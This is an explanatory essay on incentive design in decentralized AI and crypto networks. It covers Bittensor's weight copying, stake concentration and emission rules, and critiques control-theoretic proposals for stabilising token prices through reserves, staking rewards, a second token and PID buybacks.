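A validator can avoid almost all the cost of testing miners by copying other validators' scores. If validator 1 stopped testing and submitted the ceilings, 0.7 and 0.3, its share of the validators' reward would rise from 45.9% to 48.5%. Bittensor's *The Weight Copying Problem* reports that many large copiers used this method and earned more per token than any honest validator. If most validators copy, the few who still test miners effectively decide everyone's rewards, and new miners wait longer for recognition.

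The developers' remedy is to hide scores for a set time, so that copiers see only old ones. Opentensor's *Weight Copying in Bittensor* (2024) tested this by adding a simulated copier with 5% of the stake to recorded data from 30 subnets. On 20 subnets, hiding scores for between 1.2 and 22.8 hours pushed the copier's return below the median validator's. On the other ten, no delay tested was long enough.

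Even on those 20 subnets, copying remained worthwhile. A copier could instead lend its stake to an honest validator, who by default keeps 18% of the rewards. Lending is therefore better only if copying returns less than 82% of what honest validation does, which didn't happen on any of the 30 subnets. The data covered less than two days, so the results for the longest delays are especially uncertain.

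Hiding scores deters copying only if the miners' ranking changes before the scores come out. Bittensor concedes that nothing can prevent copying when the ranking is too stable. A longer delay also puts new miners at greater risk of losing their place before validators recognise their work. Inference Labs, which works on one of the subnets, argues that scores alone can't show that a validator did any testing, and proposes cryptographic proofs instead.

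For work with no correct answer, Opentensor suggested paying two validators for agreeing about the same task and deducting for how much they agree about unrelated tasks. A validator would then gain nothing by giving everything the same score. The validators would still have to submit their scores without seeing each other's.

### The 2025 study of stake and rewards

Lui and Sun (2025), in *Bittensor Protocol*, examined whether rewards follow stake or performance. Both work at FLock.io, a company that also builds decentralised AI. They collected 6.66 million daily records of 121,567 wallets on 64 subnets, from 20 March 2023 to 12 February 2025. They calculated the correlations between stake, reward and performance for miners and validators on each subnet. A correlation of 1 means two quantities follow a rising straight line exactly, and 0 means they have no straight-line relationship.

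| Correlation between | Validators | Miners |
|---|---|---|
| Stake and reward | 0.80 to 0.95 | 0.50 to 0.80 |
| Performance and reward | about 0.50 | 0.10 to 0.30 |
| Stake and performance | 0.45 to 0.65 | about 0 |

The correlations that Lui and Sun report don't establish their conclusion that stake overwhelmingly drives rewards and that Bittensor pays too little for quality. The rule for validators multiplies stake by agreement, so the designers intended a high correlation between stake and reward. Computing power and income would be just as closely related on Bitcoin, where rewards are proportional to computing power.

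The result for miners is more surprising, because a miner's own stake doesn't appear in the formula for its reward. But miners who earn a lot and keep their tokens end up with a large stake, so high rewards may be causing large stakes. Lui and Sun's daily records could help settle this by showing whether miners who add stake earn more afterwards.

Their measure of miners' performance, called trust, is also a poor guide to quality. Bittensor defines trust as the fraction of a miner's stake-weighted score that remains after clipping. In the example, A's trust is 52.5/56.5, or 93%, and B's is 60%. But a miner that every validator scores at 0.01 has a trust of 100%, because they all agree that it is nearly useless. The weak correlation between trust and reward is therefore weak evidence about whether miners are rewarded for good work. A better test would compare rewards with an independent assessment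 of what miners produced. Bittensor's software no longer calculates trust for miners.

The evidence that a few wallets dominate is stronger. On the median subnet, the richest 1% of wallets held 90% of the stake, and on more than half of subnets, fewer than 1% of wallets held a majority of it. These percentages exaggerate the problem somewhat, since most wallets belong to miners, who don't need any stake. But one person can own several wallets, so control may be more concentrated than it looks.

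Lui and Sun propose several ways to tie miners' rewards to trust. They recalculated past rewards under each one and measured how the correlations changed:

| Proposal | Performance and reward | Stake and reward |
|---|---|---|
| Adjust each reward according to trust | up to +0.04 | down by 0.02 |
| Base a fifth of a miner's ranking on trust | +0.035 | down by 0.10 |
| Base the whole ranking on trust | +0.36 | falls to about 0.05 |
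| Add a bonus of up to 20% for trust | +0.009 | down by 0.0035 |

The third proposal looks the most effective, but it would pay the nearly useless miner with a trust of 100% at least as much as the best miner on the subnet. Lui and Sun report that this proposal lowers the correlation between stake and reward by 0.91, but the drop can be at most 0.75 if the correlation started at 0.80 or less and ended at 0.05. All these calculations assume that miners and validators would have behaved the same way under the new rules.

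One proposal to prevent takeovers would cap the stake counted for each wallet at the 88th percentile of all wallets. This raises the proportion of wallets needed for a majority from 1–2% to about 20%. But a large holder could get around the cap by splitting its stake among many wallets, as with other rules that favour small participants. Registration fees and a limit on the number of validators would make this harder, though not impossible.

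### Dividing new tokens among subnets

Bittensor also has to divide new TAO among its subnets. Until February 2025, the 64 largest validators set each subnet's share by stake-weighted vote. The network then gave each subnet its own token, which people buy with TAO from an automated pool. It divided new TAO in proportion to these tokens' prices, so investors replaced validators in deciding which subnets to support.

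A high price can outlast a subnet's popularity, so in November 2025 the network adopted Taoflow, a rule that rewarded subnets for attracting more TAO than investors withdrew. According to Gaspar's *State of Bittensor* (2026), subnets with revenue could earn more TAO by spending that revenue on their own tokens, and several of the largest did. Others could reduce withdrawals by not paying miners, who tend to sell what they earn. By 16 April 2026, 67 of the 128 subnets were burning at least 99% of their miners' rewards. Some may have had little work for miners, but the rule gave all of them a reason to stop paying.

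The developers first tried to repair the measure by subtracting the TAO the network itself had put into each subnet, as TAO Daily's *Why NetTaoFlow Could Reshape Subnet Competition* describes. In June 2026, according to Bittensor's *Emission*, the network returned to splitting new TAO by token price and added a penalty for burning miners' rewards. If two subnets' tokens cost 0.06 and 0.04 TAO, the subnets would normally split the new TAO 60 to 40. If the first burns half of its miners' rewards, its price counts as 0.03, and the split becomes 43 to 57.

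A further change on 27 July, which Taostats' *Tao Emission* describes, moved TAO from weak subnets to strong ones. In the version that Bittensor's *Emissions* gave in late November, the software multiplies each subnet's share *s* by

1 / (1 + (*θ*/*s*)³),

where *θ* is normally the 32nd-highest share. It then scales the results to add up to 100%. Before that scaling, a subnet with a share of twice *θ* keeps 89% of it, one at *θ* keeps half, and one at half of *θ* keeps only 11%.

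Prices still aren't an independent measure of demand. The software adds a subnet's TAO to the pool where its token trades, up to a limit, and spends the rest buying the token. These purchases raise the price that determines the subnet's next share.

TAO has a maximum supply of 21 million, like Bitcoin. Its first halving came in December 2025 and cut issuance from 1 TAO to 0.5 per 12-second block, or 3,600 a day. Halvings depend on the number of tokens issued rather than the number of blocks. About 11.2 million have been issued, so the next halving, at 15.75 million, is more than three years away at the current rate.

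The halving cut in half the TAO going into the pools where miners sell their subnet tokens. It affects miners only through the price of those tokens, because each subnet pays them in its own token, on a separate schedule.

Because the rules keep changing, it matters who controls them. In April 2026 Covenant AI, which ran three large subnets, left the network. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reports that Covenant's founder, Sam Dare, accused Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves of keeping control of the network and suspending Covenant's issuance. TAO fell by 15% before partly recovering to $294. Steeves replied that he can't suspend a subnet's issuance, according to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit*. The current software has a setting that cuts off a subnet's TAO, so the disagreement is about who can use it.

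### Paying customers

Some outside customers use Bittensor. Reading Football Club, for example, processes match footage with a subnet's video software, according to an investor's report covered by The Block. The total is hard to measure because the ledger records token transfers but not customers' requests to AI models. Gaspar, who also owns a firm that tracks subnets, puts revenue at more than $17 million a year in spring 2026. DefiLlama, which tracks blockchain fees, counted $481,708 over 30 days in June, or about $5.9 million a year. The investor Seth Bloomberg, in *Bittensor's AI Compute Subnets Collectively Reach $20M ARR*, claims $20 million a year for three subnets alone.

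All of these figures are small compared with the subsidy. At $294 per TAO, a year's issuance is worth about $386 million. Even at $50, it would be worth $66 million, more than three times Bloomberg's figure. The value can also change quickly for reasons unrelated to the service. TAO fell by 10.9% in a day in November 2026. *TAO’s 10.9% Slide Looks Like a Liquidity Exit* (Brooks, 2026) attributes the fall mainly to a wider retreat from cryptocurrencies.

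Chutes, a subnet that runs AI models for customers, received 14.4% of all new TAO in early 2026. The blog post *Bittensor and TAO* cites estimates by the research firm Pine Analytics that this was worth $52 million a year, compared with $1.3–2.4 million in verifiable revenue. Supporters correctly point out in TAO Daily's *“The $TAO Bear Case” and the Rebuttal* that new TAO doesn't go directly to participants, but the tokens they do receive can be worth more. In an example from Bittensor's documentation, the subnet Targon receives 0.0377 TAO per block while paying its participants a token worth 0.0566 TAO. They couldn't all sell at that price, but the subsidy is still large.

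Chutes charges about 85% less than its competitors. To replace a $52 million subsidy at its present level of use, it would have to raise prices at least 23-fold, to more than three times what competitors charge. It might not need to replace the whole subsidy, since free entry implies that miners would leave as rewards fell, which would reduce costs. AMBCrypto reported that Pine Analytics expected the next halving, in late 2026 or 2027, to test this. TAO's next halving is much further off, but Gaspar estimates that the oldest subnets' tokens could start halving in 2027, which would cut the number of tokens their miners receive.

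## Proposals to steady a token's price by feedback

Most networks pay miners in tokens, but miners pay for electricity, machines and rent in ordinary money. A miner who earns 100 tokens a week and spends $80 makes $20 when a token is worth $1 and loses $10 when it is worth 70 cents. Users have a similar problem if the service price is set in tokens. Storage priced at 500 tokens a month goes from $500 to $750 if the token rises from $1 to $1.50, and a company with a fixed budget may leave.

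A designer can set amounts in dollars rather than tokens, as Helium does with its data credits and its floor on deployers' earnings, but token holders then bear more of the risk. Three proposals try to steady the token's price with a closed-loop rule. Zhang's closed-loop reward had a related aim but amplified the changes it responded to.

### A reserve that issues and buys back tokens

Akcin, Streit and colleagues (2022), in *A Control Theoretic Approach to Infrastructure-Centric Blockchain Tokenomics*, propose a reserve that the network's software controls. Users pay it dollars for the service. It pays miners in tokens and spends dollars on buying tokens back. Let *S* now be the number of tokens in circulation, *P* the tokens that miners receive in a period, *B* the dollars the reserve spends on buybacks, and *d* any premium it offers over the market price *K*. Then

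*S*(*t* + 1) = *S*(*t*) + *P*(*t*) − *B*(*t*) / (*K*(*t*) + *d*(*t*)).

The reserve's dollars rise with users' payments and fall with *B*. Its token holdings change by the same amount as *S* but in the opposite direction, so "minting" here only means moving tokens out of the reserve, and "burning" means moving them back in. The token price is *K* = *D*/*S*, where *D* is the total dollar value of the tokens people want to hold.

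The designer chooses a path for the price, *K**, and normal levels of buybacks and payments, *B** and *P**. The software then looks for the plan that minimises this sum over the coming periods:

*β*₁(*K* − *K**)² + *β*₂(*B* − *B**)² + *β*₃(*P* − *P**)².

The three weights determine how much intervention the designer will accept to keep the price closer to the path. The software uses model predictive control, which means it plans with forecasts of demand and income, carries out only the first step, and plans again when new figures arrive.

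Suppose 1,000 tokens circulate at $1 and *D* is forecast to grow to $1,020. To hold the price at $1, the reserve pays miners 20 more tokens than it buys back. If *D* is forecast to fall to $980, the reserve has to buy back 20 more tokens than it pays out.

Akcin and colleagues simulated this controller against two alternatives. One was a fixed rule that spends all income on buying back tokens and pays out the same number, so the supply never changes. The other was a PID controller, a standard industrial rule that reacts to errors as they occur. The predictive controller scored 2.4 times better than PID on artificial demand and 2.7 times better on demand patterns from Helium. The reported p-value matches the result their test gives when one method wins all of nine or ten paired trials.

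The score was the sum that the predictive controller minimises, which gave that controller an advantage over a rival that doesn't minimise anything. The simulated demand also didn't react to the controller, and Akcin and colleagues acknowledge that Helium's miners and users might have behaved differently under their rule. They also wrongly attribute a collapse in the fixed rule's price to excessive token payments. That rule keeps supply constant, so in their model only falling demand can lower the price.

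### When holders decide whether to sell

The simplest version of the model assumes that people will sell to the reserve at the market price. Akcin and colleagues then let holders choose, which creates a leader-follower game (economists call it a Stackelberg game). The reserve announces a price, and holders respond by selling a fraction *α* of their tokens. They maximise

*αS*(*K* + *d*) + (1 − *α*)*γSK*′,

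where *K*′ is the price they expect next period and *γ* is a discount for waiting and risk.

Suppose there are 1,000 tokens priced at $1, demand is steady at $1,000, and *γ* is 0.95. If the reserve buys back 100 tokens and issues none, 900 will remain and the price will rise to $1.11. A small holder, who treats that price as given, values keeping a token at 0.95 × $1.11, or about $1.056. The reserve must therefore offer a premium of 5.6 cents per token and spend $105.56 instead of $100.

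Now suppose one holder has 400 of the tokens, and the buyback fails if that holder refuses. Refusing leaves 400 tokens at $1, worth $380 after the discount. Selling 100 leaves 300 tokens at $1.11, worth about $317. The holder therefore needs only $63 for the 100 tokens, because the sale raises the value of the other 300. For a holder with a share *s* of all tokens, the lowest acceptable price is

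*γK*′(1 − *s*).

| Share of all tokens | Lowest acceptable price | Premium over $1 |
|---|---|---|
| Negligible | $1.056 | 5.6 cents |
| 10% | $0.95 | −5 cents |
| 40% | $0.63 | −37 cents |
| 100% | $0 | −$1 |

The factor 1 − *s* also appeared in the contest between Bitcoin miners. Here it arises because a holder with 40% of the tokens gets 40% of the benefit when the reserve removes tokens.

Large holders are therefore cheaper to buy from, but only if their refusal would stop the buyback. If the reserve can buy from others, the large holder gains from the higher price without selling and again wants $1.056. A holder who knows the reserve has to buy might also refuse and wait for a better offer. The model excludes this because holders look only one period ahead.

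Akcin and colleagues justify the premium by describing owners who hold their tokens because they expect the price to rise, as in the first row of the table. But they model all owners as a single player, as in the last row, where no premium is necessary. The premium also depends on the assumption that expectations don't affect the market price. On a real exchange, few people would sell at $1 today if they were confident of getting $1.11 next week, so the market price would rise before the reserve bought anything.

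### Raising validators' rewards when demand falls

In *Single-Token vs Two-Token Blockchain Tokenomics*, Kiayias, Lazos and Penna look for a rule that steadies the price of a proof-of-stake network's token without the dollars a reserve needs. When users want fewer tokens, the software raises validators' rewards, so validators lock up more tokens and keep them off the market.

In their model, identical users and validators trade once a round, and *r* is the interest rate they could earn elsewhere. The main theorem covers every equilibrium in which participants of the same type hold the same amount and the token price changes at a constant rate, including zero. In all of these, users spend tokens worth a constant fraction of the service's value, and validators stake a constant multiple of the reward. If the price is steady and the software divides the reward *R* in proportion to stake, *n*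 validators together lock up

*R*(*n* − 1) / (*nr*)

tokens. This is the formula for computing power in the Bitcoin contest, with lost interest in place of the cost of running machines. With many validators and an interest rate of 5% a round, a reward of 1,000 tokens supports a stake of about 20,000.

Validators sell whatever part of their reward they don't add to their stake. The price holds without buybacks if users want at least that many tokens. Let *F* be the number users buy for the next round. With many validators, the condition is

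*R*(*t* + 1) ≥ (1 + *r*)*R*(*t*) − *rF*(*t* + 1).

Suppose users have been buying 1,000 tokens a round at $1 and permanently cut back to 800. The next reward must be at least 1.05 × 1,000 − 0.05 × 800, or 1,010 tokens. Validators then add 200 tokens to their stake and sell the other 800 to users, so the price stays at $1. But the larger stake earns a larger reward, and users still buy only 800:

| Rounds after the fall | Tokens users buy | Reward | Stake |
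|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1,000 | 1,000 | 20,000 |
| 1 | 800 | 1,010 | 20,200 |
| 10 | 800 | 1,126 | 22,516 |
| 50 | 800 | 3,093 | 61,870 |

Kiayias and colleagues call this growth a potential "death spiral". They show that a designer can avoid it by setting the first reward low enough, but the right level depends on demand in every future round. The software can easily correct for higher demand than expected by selling new tokens to users, but if demand is lower than expected, it has no dollars to buy tokens back.

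### What validators have to believe

Users' purchases are the only money that comes in from outside. At 5% interest, $1,000 a round forever is worth $20,000 today, which matches the original stake. After purchases fall to $800 a round, they are worth $16,000, but the rule puts the stake at $20,200 and keeps raising it. The difference grows by 5% a round. Validators can justify holding the tokens only by expecting to sell them later at the same price, so the rule has created a bubble.

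In the proof in the full version of Kiayias and colleagues' paper, a validator holds a token today only if next round's expected price plus the reward, after discounting, is worth at least today's price. With a 5% reward and 5% interest, a validator holds a $1 token only if they expect it to be worth at least $1 next round.

Suppose validators see a 5% chance each round that the community will abandon the rule and the price will halve. The expected price is then 97.5 cents, so validators need a return of 7.7% instead of 5%, and the reward on 20,200 tokens has to be about 1,554 tokens instead of 1,010. The stake then grows faster, which gives validators more reason to doubt that the rule will last. Such doubt would be reasonable, given how often Bittensor has changed its reward rules. High returns also don't guarantee that people will lock up tokens, as Filecoin's falling capacity showed.

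### A second token

The spiral occurs because validators stake the same token that users spend. Kiayias and colleagues therefore propose two tokens. Users pay with token B, while validators stake token A and earn only B. Networks such as NEO already separate these roles.

When users cut their purchases from 1,000 to 800 B tokens, the software cuts the reward to 800. Validators sell all of them, so supply matches demand at $1 and no stake builds up. The software needs a forecast for only one round ahead.

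The loss falls on token A, which works like a share that pays dividends in B. If there are 1,000 A tokens, each earns $1 a round before the fall and 80 cents after it, so at 5% interest its value drops from $20 to $16. The ledger becomes cheaper to attack because the stake that protects it has lost a fifth of its value. A could still have a bubble of its own if its price started above $20, but the rule doesn't make one necessary.

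A steady price for B helps users budget, but it doesn't steady validators' income. They earn 20% fewer dollars after the fall, while their running costs stay the same.

### Buybacks with a PID controller

*A Control Theoretic Approach to Decentralized AI Economy Stabilization* (January 2026), whose lead author works at FLock.io, again proposes a dollar reserve, funded by fees that the network collects in a stablecoin, a token meant to stay at $1. When the network's own token trades below a target price, the software supports the price by spending part of the reserve to buy tokens and burn them. It never sells tokens, so it can't counter a rise in the price.

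PID stands for proportional, integral and derivative. The proportional term responds to the present gap between the target and the price. The integral term adds up past gaps, so a small gap that persists leads to a growing response. The derivative term responds to the change in the gap, increasing spending as the gap widens and reducing it as the gap closes. If *e* is the gap, the controller calculates

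*u*(*t*) = *ae*(*t*) + *b*(*e*(1) + … + *e*(*t*)) + *c*(*e*(*t*) − *e*(*t* − 1)).

If *u* is positive, the software spends a fraction tanh(*u*) of the maximum the designer allows. This fraction rises from zero towards one as *u* grows. The table uses *a* = 2, *b* = 1 and *c* = 1, and assumes a maximum of $100,000 in each period:

| Period | Gap | Proportional | Integral | Derivative | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
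| 1 | 5% | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 | $19,700 |
| 2 | 10% | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.05 | $38,000 |
| 3 | 10% | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0 | $42,200 |
| 4 | 2% | 0.04 | 0.27 | −0.08 | $22,600 |

In the fourth period the gap has almost closed, but the integral term keeps spending high. Simulations with some terms removed show the same trade-off. The proportional term alone left a lasting gap of 4.2%. Adding the integral term cut the gap to 0.1% but raised the largest overshoot from 18.5% to 25.4%. With all three terms, the gap was 0.3% and the overshoot 8.4%.

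The main experiment ran each rule 1,000 times in each of six scenarios, with each run covering a simulated year. Two of the scenarios were:

| Rule | Volatility, turbulent market | Operators leaving | Volatility, drop in demand | Operators leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No buybacks | 0.89 | 28.4% | 0.78 | 55.2% |
| Fixed share of revenue | 0.75 | 24.2% | 0.70 | 45.2% |
| Buy below a threshold | 0.55 | 19.5% | 0.62 | 32.4% |
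| Machine-learned rule | 0.45 | 11.5% | 0.51 | 18.5% |
| PID | 0.30 | 8.1% | 0.39 | 14.1% |
| Predictive control | 0.26 | 7.2% | 0.35 | 11.2% |

The paper's two headline results use different baselines. Volatility fell 66% compared with no buybacks, while departures fell from 19.5% under the threshold rule to 8.1%. Predictive control outperformed PID in both scenarios, but the paper treats it as an ideal that would cost too much to run on a blockchain.

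In the simulation, more operators leave when there are no buybacks, even though they then receive all the fees. The result therefore depends on how strongly the simulated operators react to price swings, which the modellers chose partly by intuition. The simulated token also trades in a single automated pool, where a $50,000 purchase raises the price by about 10% if the pool holds $1 million on the dollar side. A real token usually trades in several places, and sellers elsewhere would undo part of that rise.

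The paper also proves that the treasury can never run out, because the software spends only a fraction of it each period, but the proof omits the fixed operating costs that appear elsewhere in the model. If the treasury starts with $1 million, receives no revenue, spends its maximum of 10% each period and also pays $5,000 a period in costs, it is empty after 29 periods.

If a treasury buys predictably, a trader can exploit it by selling enough tokens to push the price down and then selling it the rest. In the strongest simulated attack, this succeeded 94.1% of the time against the ordinary PID controller and drained 48.2% of the treasury. Limits on the integral term and on the speed of the response cut these figures to 32.1% and 8.5%. In the printed formula, the derivative term increases spending after a sudden fall because the fall widens the gap, although the term is meant to treat such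 a fall as noise.

### When demand doesn't come back

Under all these rules, a permanent fall in demand is harder to offset than a temporary one. Suppose people want to hold $800 of tokens instead of $1,000, and 1,000 tokens are in circulation. To keep the price at $1, the reserve that Akcin and colleagues propose must buy 200 tokens for about $200. If users pay $8 a week, that takes 25 weeks of income, and any tokens paid to miners in the meantime add to the number it must buy. Otherwise the designer has to accept a price of 80 cents.

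The PID controller avoids this choice because its target is a moving average of the token's own price. When the price falls, the target follows it down, and the treasury stops buying once the two meet. The treasury's purchases have slowed the fall by then, but it paid more for the tokens than they were later worth.

Zhao, Ching and Wong (2026), in *Design an Algorithmic Stablecoin based on a Predictive PID Controller*, simulated a token with a fixed target price range under random shocks, including permanent 20% falls in demand. The price returned to the range after every shock in all 24 runs. But in their model, the controller removes tokens from circulation at no cost. A real network would have to own those tokens already, buy them, or stop people from trading them.

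| Proposal | Must measure | Dollar reserve | Result of a permanent fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive reserve | Token price, future demand and income | Yes | Reserve shrinks or target falls |
| Higher staking rewards, one token | Value of the service in all future rounds | No | Rewards and stake keep growing |
| Separate staking token | Value of the service next round | No | Staking token loses value |
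| PID buybacks | Average token price | Yes | Target follows the price down |

Traders can manipulate a token price most easily when few people are trading. The value of a service is harder to measure, because the ledger records what users paid rather than what the service was worth to them. Kiayias and colleagues leave the choice of a substitute measure, and who could manipulate it, to future work. Validators might leave transactions out of blocks in a one-token system, where they gain if demand looks low, or pose as users in a two-token system, where they gain if it looks high.

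### Evidence from live markets

None of the three proposals comes with a test in a live market, and stability in a simulation is not evidence that real traders would keep a price stable. The closest working example is RAI, a stablecoin backed by other cryptocurrency. *Improving DeFi Mechanisms with Dynamic Games and Optimal Control* (Strohmeyer, Vishwanath and Fridovich-Keil, 2024) reports that RAI's controller uses only the proportional term to adjust the price at which people can redeem the token for collateral. In the paper's simulations, a token modelled on RAI strayed from $1 by 2.4 cents on average, compared with 2.0 cents for a fixed redemption price and 1.0 cent for the paper's own predictive controller. This was a harsh test because RAI doesn't aim for a fixed dollar value, and the paper identifies a lack of faithful market simulations as a key problem.

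Ordinary buybacks have a longer record. Khatri, in *The Funding*, a newsletter from The Block, reports that crypto projects spent more than $1.4 billion on their own tokens in 2025, while many of those tokens' prices stayed flat or fell sharply. Helium paused its programme after seeing no effect on the market. These figures show that large purchases often fail to prevent a fall, but not what would have happened without them. A feedback rule might time the purchases better.

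TerraUSD shows how quickly confidence in a token can disappear. Its rules for creating and destroying tokens were meant to keep its price at $1 without a full reserve of dollars. Zhao and colleagues report that it reached a market value of more than $60 billion in 15 months, then lost over 90% of its value within seven days. They used its prices from the calm year before the collapse to start some of their simulations.
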